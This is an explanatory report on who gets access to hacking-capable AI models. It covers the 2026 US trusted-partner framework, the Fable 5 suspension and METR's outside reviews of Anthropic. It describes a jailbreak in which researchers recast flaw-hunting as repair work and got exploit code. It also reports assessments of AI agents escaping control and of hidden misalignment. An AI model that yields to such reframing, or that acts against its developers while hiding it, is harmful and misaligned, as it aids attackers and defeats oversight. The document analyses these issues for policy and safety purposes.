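Anthropic chose the members itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosted Claude Mythos Preview for some of them, and its staff contacted the organisations on an "initial allow-list", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Companies that the internet depends on and maintainers of widely used open-source software came first.

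By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. That day Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because a successful attack on the software of any one of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

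The IMF gives its Flexible Credit Line to countries that have managed their economies well, whereas Anthropic picked mainly organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Anthropic's approach is sensible for a defensive tool, but an important organisation can still employ someone who would misuse it.

An invitation list also couldn't grow fast enough. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools to defend themselves. It admitted that it lacked safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them.

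### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

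A developer with such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it.

All of this is formally voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Trump pulled an earlier version over worries that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials pushed for 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security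 Executive Order* (2026)).

Morrison Foerster pointed out that taking part could let a developer influence who becomes a trusted partner and win credibility with the security agencies. A company that is turned down as a partner has no remedy under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, before the agencies had finished the framework. At the government's request, it gave access only to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

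It isn't clear who made the final choice of partners. The Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) described them as approved by the administration, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved them customer by customer. OpenAI described a smaller role for the government, saying that the company shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

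OpenAI had rated the model below "critical" on its own scale for hacking risk. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still thought a phased release made sense, because such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It objected to the government's part in the process, which it said should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people defending networks.

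The restriction lasted 13 days, from the start of the preview to the public release on 9 July. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios on 7 July that OpenAI had a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

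That is probably true legally, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, which forced Anthropic to take them offline.

OpenAI's customers waited less than two weeks under the improvised process, while Colombia waited more than five months. But a customer that wasn't approved in those two weeks had no published standard to cite and nobody to appeal to. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

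### How applicants get in now

Organisations no longer need an invitation to get access to a model of this class. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use the current model through two verification programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences. In October Anthropic replaced the security programme's single level of access with three tiers. Each tier adjusts the safety classifiers to a different degree, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

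| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

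Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for recently discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client.

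These requirements are better than the ones Megaspeed met, since a new shell company would fail them. But someone could buy an older firm to pass, and a talented criminal could earn a certificate or find a software flaw. Most of the evidence shows that an applicant is real and competent, but honesty is much harder to document.

Anthropic looks for information that the applicant doesn't control. It prefers links to public registries and certificate directories, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The IMF lacked this kind of independent source in Senegal. But when an applicant describes its own security measures, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic accepts the applicant's attestation.

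Under an October version of the rules, Anthropic may refuse an organisation that a government could force to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with those that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). A refused applicant can try again after seven days. The US government helps review every applicant for Specialized Access, but Project Glasswing members moved into that tier without new approval for the models available then. Some organisations that Anthropic invited in the spring may therefore hold its highest level of access without having gone through its most thorough review.

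OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Its help page lists the factors OpenAI weighs, including the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could help the wider cybersecurity field. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish a checklist of acceptable evidence. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission.

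Anthropic's tiers cover later models as it releases them, so one approval can carry over to a much stronger model, while OpenAI decides access model by model. A customer with only Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faces standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and even a Red customer needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's approach means more paperwork for customers, but it is safer when models' abilities change within months, because a firm that can be trusted with one model may not guard a stronger one well enough.

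### The framework nobody outside has seen

The agencies finished the government's framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with a group of invited companies, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed.

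According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Outsiders could not tell which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could become one.

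Demand for approved status was still strong. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership "may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about how the programme works.

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework remained unreleased. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

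The IMF's approach is almost the reverse, since it keeps only failed applications secret.

| | Flexible Credit Line | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's programme | US trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Nine, with an indicator for each | A list of accepted evidence | General factors | None |
| Who decides | IMF Board | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Developer and government together |
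| Explanation of an approval | Staff report, normally public | Email to the applicant | Private reply | Unknown |
| End of access | One or two years, with a review after twelve months on a two-year line | No published date | No published date | Unknown |

When the IMF made an exception to its criteria for Colombia in 2024, staff explained the approval in writing, so outsiders could debate whether it made sense. Outsiders cannot do this when a customer is approved as a trusted partner for restricted AI models.

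### Reasons for secrecy and speed

The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. If developers knew the tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign spy agency could learn which abilities worry the US most. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because a hacker who wanted a restricted model could break into a partner's systems instead of the developer's.

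Officials also want to avoid slow procedures. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). Writing an ordinary regulation can take longer than a model stays at the frontier, and even repealing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months.

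These reasons don't apply to the criteria for partners. A government can announce that it admits, say, electricity companies above a certain size that pass a security audit, without revealing any test questions or company names.

### Who gains from an unpublished rulebook

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Smaller developers told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that such frameworks could steer customers towards models that look "government-approved". In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers (Stan (2026),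 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

The review also has disadvantages for leading developers. They may have to hold back a finished model for up to 30 days, and they can't use it freely in the meantime. Many companies with weaker models will probably avoid the review, as will those that release their weights.

The complaint is stronger coming from would-be customers. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need better tools, but they are poorly placed to find out informally how to become a partner, whereas a large bank can call the developer or hire a lobbyist. Developers also help choose the partners, and have an interest in proposing their biggest clients.

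Critics who disagree about regulation in general agree that the scheme is too secretive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would leave most of the order in place. First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Second, non-profit research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would be outside assessors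 of the secret benchmarking. The NSA director currently both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

The research centres have the security clearances and secure buildings for this, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But the government funds them, so they would be better at checking for technical errors than political ones. An extra assessor would also add time to a process that has only 30 days. The published criteria seem the easier reform, since they would cost little and, once written, would not delay the process.

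### What happens after admission

After approving a customer, Anthropic relies mostly on monitoring how the customer uses the model. Mythos customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that automated systems can look for misuse and people can review what those systems flag.

Some customers are exempt from this storage and can still join the security programme. Only exempt customers can currently join through Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged requests. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the automated checks on data that customers store themselves.

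Suppose a dishonest testing firm gets Red Team Access and starts planning attacks on other companies' software on day 1, and Anthropic notices on day 45. Anthropic can close the account that day and end the firm's use of the model. With 30 days of stored data, it can see which flaws the firm found from day 16 onwards and warn the affected companies. It can't see flaws found in the first 15 days unless it kept flagged material for longer, and if the firm had an exemption, there might be no record at all. The attack programs the firm has already copied will keep working until someone fixes the software.

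Several smaller controls work automatically. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit in one of the top two tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A workspace that doesn't meet the login requirements stays inactive. As with Colombia's credit line, nobody has to accuse the customer of anything, but these rules cover only conditions that a computer can check.

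Neither company's public rules include a scheduled review or an expiry date for approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But someone has to notice a problem and act, possibly against a high-paying customer.

Anthropic's published grounds for removing a customer from its programme include serving outside clients without approval. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme page names a removed customer or gives the number of removals, so outsiders cannot tell whether there is little misuse or the monitoring misses it. The companies could publish the number of removals and the reasons for them without identifying anyone.

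## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models already in use, because of a jailbreak in one of them. Anthropic, which had developed both, could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. The public went without the more widely used one for 18 days.

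### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safety classifiers meant to keep users away from the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

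*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that relations between Anthropic and officials were already strained. Weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get its restricted Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

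Meanwhile, Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused to look for security flaws in a piece of code, but helped when they presented the same job as ordinary repair work. Repairing a flaw requires finding it first, so the model's answers could also help an attacker. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about another subject, and officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

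The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. He told the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement would last "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain what the danger was. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

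### Why Americans lost access too

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreign users in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

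The suspension also affected people the government had no concerns about, because Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationality. If it had checked passports at sign-up, it could have obeyed the order by closing only foreign accounts. Those checks would have heavily burdened ordinary customers, and closing foreign accounts would still have cut off users in Britain and Japan over a risk the government associated mainly with China.

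Anthropic already knew who its Mythos 5 customers were. But an American bank's security team may well include foreigners, so a list of American companies did not solve the problem by itself. Lutnick later solved it by exempting named organisations and their foreign employees, which he could have done in the first letter.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners.

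People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but not its weights or code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But BIS has said before that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

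### Getting the models back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI developer knows how to build. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement that would include a way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

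Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He credited "significant progress" in the talks and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

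Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Opus 4.8, an older model, answers any request the classifier blocks. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, but didn't say how much more often.

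Suppose users send Fable 5 a million repair requests a day, and 100 of them come from attackers using Amazon's technique. The new classifier would stop 99 of those. If it also wrongly stopped one honest request in 100, about 10,000 honest requests a day would go to the weaker model, roughly 100 for every malicious request stopped. The 99 percent is Anthropic's figure and the other numbers are hypothetical, but any filter for a rare kind of misuse has this problem.

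In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, which replaces Fable 5, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon. Unless Opus 4.8 has safeguards that make it refuse, attackers could get much the same help from it. So either the new classifier protects very little, or Anthropic's tests understated how unusual Fable 5 was.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its fixes, to set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

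In IMF terms, the classifier resembles a prior action. The commitments are closer to structural benchmarks, but they are vague because they contain no amounts or deadlines. Anthropic could give officials a model three days or thirty days before release and claim in either case to have kept its promise.

### The evidence for the order

Officials had a better case than the short letter suggests. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal. Anthropic had also spent two months saying that its Mythos models were too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was a Mythos model behind filters that were known to be imperfect. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, notes that by Anthropic's own account, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours.

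The administration also says it tried a milder remedy first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. But the company argued from the start that the jailbreak was minor, and officials took this as a lack of seriousness.

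A second motive may have mattered more. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak.

Suspicion about who was using Mythos 5 would explain why it was shut off, which the jailbreak alone does not. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards by design, and a way around Fable 5's filters did not make it more dangerous. The suspicion would also explain why Mythos 5 was restored to a vetted list of American organisations while Fable 5 had to wait for better filters.

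In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's main defence is that other models could do what Fable 5 did. It says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them these abilities. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the suspension lifted. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards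 "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had judged too weak.

Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Kahn (2026) recounts in *‘Fix this code’* that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. She thought blocking such work would mainly hurt defenders. But she saw the report because Anthropic asked her to review it.

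Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them work in security, so they were losing a useful tool but also know what the rival models can do.

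The only independent measurement came later, when FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, compared four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI published the results on 29 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they don't show how the June version would have done.

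Officials who got a credible warning on Thursday night couldn't have known by Friday how serious it was, so a pause of a few days to find out would have been reasonable. The long shutdown is much harder to justify, because government testers could have tried Amazon's requests on Fable 5 and half a dozen weaker models within days. That would have settled most of the argument, and publishing the results would have let outsiders check them.

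### Suspension without a rulebook

An IMF borrower knows months ahead which figures the Board will examine and roughly when. Anthropic learned of the government's objection on the day it lost access, and no published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. The executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier set up only a voluntary process, which agencies had not yet designed.

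The letter set no date for a review either. Colombia's credit line also stayed closed until somebody acted, but the Colombian government had known the deadline for a year and knew which review would reopen the line. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody had published the standard an application would have to meet.

The decision also received less review than an ordinary export licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through such a process. This makes the letters fast. Less than five hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, while the IMF took about a month to suspend Senegal's programme after the government disclosed the false figures. That speed would matter a great deal in a real emergency, such as a jailbreak that let anyone attack a power grid.

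The IMF's Board can also choose something between full payment and none, such as a waiver with tighter targets. In June, officials gave Anthropic only hours to choose between a fix and withdrawal. They could have let Anthropic send all security-related requests to a weaker model while they investigated, without affecting other users' work. They could also have restricted Fable 5 to users with a verified identity.

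The IMF tends to err in the opposite direction, by lending for too long. It kept lending to Argentina partly because stopping would have endangered its own money, but the US government had no loan to lose. Its order hurt Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, and customers who had done nothing wrong. A gatekeeper that loses little by stopping access has little reason to be careful, so it has a greater need than the IMF for rules about when to stop.

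Kessler seemed content with the result. He told the committee that companies had now learned that BIS could restrict who gets a model if its developer ignores the voluntary process. Developers will probably cooperate more as a result, but they may also become less willing to report jailbreaks they find to the government, since a report could lead to a shutdown.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic addressed the missing trigger by publishing an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's level is based on its total score across four questions.

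| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single flaw | Many targets and tasks |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
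| How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum sets the minimum level. The scorer may raise the level, for instance if a fix will take a long time, but can't lower it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated 0 overall, whatever it scores on the others. Amazon's technique would score high on the last two questions, because it was easy to use and, once the press had described it, easy to find. But in Anthropic's tests it gave attackers nothing new, so it would be rated 0. If the government's testers had found that Fable 5 spotted even a few flaws that no other model could, the rating would have been higher. The scale would have focused the June dispute on whether the technique gave attackers anything new, which both sides could test.

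It matters who does the testing, because a developer that scores its own jailbreaks, like Senegal's finance ministry, supplies the figures that decide its own access. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outside researchers already complain that developers dispute how serious jailbreaks are and set their own deadlines for fixing them. CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other models and judge its severity on a similar four-part test.

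The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is sensible for a single finding, but each powerful model that a developer releases raises the baseline for the next one. A jailbreak could eventually rate 0 simply because several companies had already released equally dangerous models.

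The draft also leaves open what should follow from most ratings. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't name a level at which it would withdraw a model. An IMF performance criterion, by contrast, comes with a consequence. CNAS proposes responses that escalate with the risk, from repairing the jailbreak, to limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access.

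By 10 November 2026 the industry had not settled on a scale for rating jailbreaks. That day Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, was proposing one modelled on the standard ratings for software flaws. Its criteria are close to those in Anthropic's draft, including how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and how easy it is to use. Even if every developer adopted the scale, the Commerce Department could still send another letter over a jailbreak the industry had rated minor.

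## Outside reviews of AI developers: METR's 2026 assessments

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the Commerce Department each relied on tests that outsiders couldn't check. The IMF settles such questions by sending a mission to the borrower and submitting the mission's report to the Board.

Nobody does that whole job for AI. The organization that comes closest is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading models and studies the companies that build them.

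### Who could send a mission

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though developers give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies could escape their control. The pilot resembles the IMF's practice of examining all its members in the same way, but it covered four companies for one month.

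Governments have testers too, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US. Private firms have also begun to offer testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money.

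An outside reviewer's independence is hard to ensure. During METR's longest stay at Anthropic, one member of its team had been talking to the company about a job and turned down an offer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. A government that keeps IMF staff away from its accounts doesn't get its next loan instalment, whereas a developer that keeps METR out loses only some goodwill.

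### October: a review of Anthropic's own risk report

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July. One section deals with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, perhaps while hiding it.

METR's three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made only small changes after Anthropic commented.

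In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have caught a higher risk.

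A verdict based on a model's limited abilities becomes less reliable as models improve. METR published this verdict on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned of this difference only because METR had read both versions.

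METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed a different section of an earlier Risk Report, on AI taking over research work (METR 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct the public version.

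An outside reviewer can catch an error like that, which is useful, but neither review required anyone to make a decision. By contrast, if IMF staff told the Board that a borrower was probably sound but that its accounts didn't prove it, the directors would have to pay, wait or grant a waiver.

### November: how fast AI speeds up its own development

METR had far better access for its second assessment. The equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw data on training methods and computing power, as well as test scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to run the unreleased models itself.

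METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is a problem for efforts to control AI by rationing chips, because a developer can speed up without using up its ration any faster.

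The estimate's weaknesses are mostly in what it measures. It rests on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score so high on many of these tests that further improvement is hard to see. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it's unclear how well the findings carry over to more complex work.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms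 are improving and details of what might slow its research down.

The reason for the redactions is fair, since details of better training methods could help every rival go faster. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. METR can, and that is the main benefit of giving it inside access. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team couldn't repeat METR's analysis from the published text.

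METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a good deal within ten weeks, as the table shows. The first row covers a short check that METR (2026) made before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1.

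| Published | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days with the model | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| 20 October, misalignment | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact it, but it did neither |
| 5 November, speed of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact it, which it did heavily |

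On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff much the same access to its internal tools as employees have. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The company can still require some redactions.

### What the November assessment changed

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

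In its public Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

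Senegal's finance ministry gave everyone the same wrong figures. Anthropic did better, because METR got a fuller account than the public did. But a company has most reason to round in its own favour when it is close to a threshold it wrote itself, and readers of the public report would not have known how close Anthropic was.

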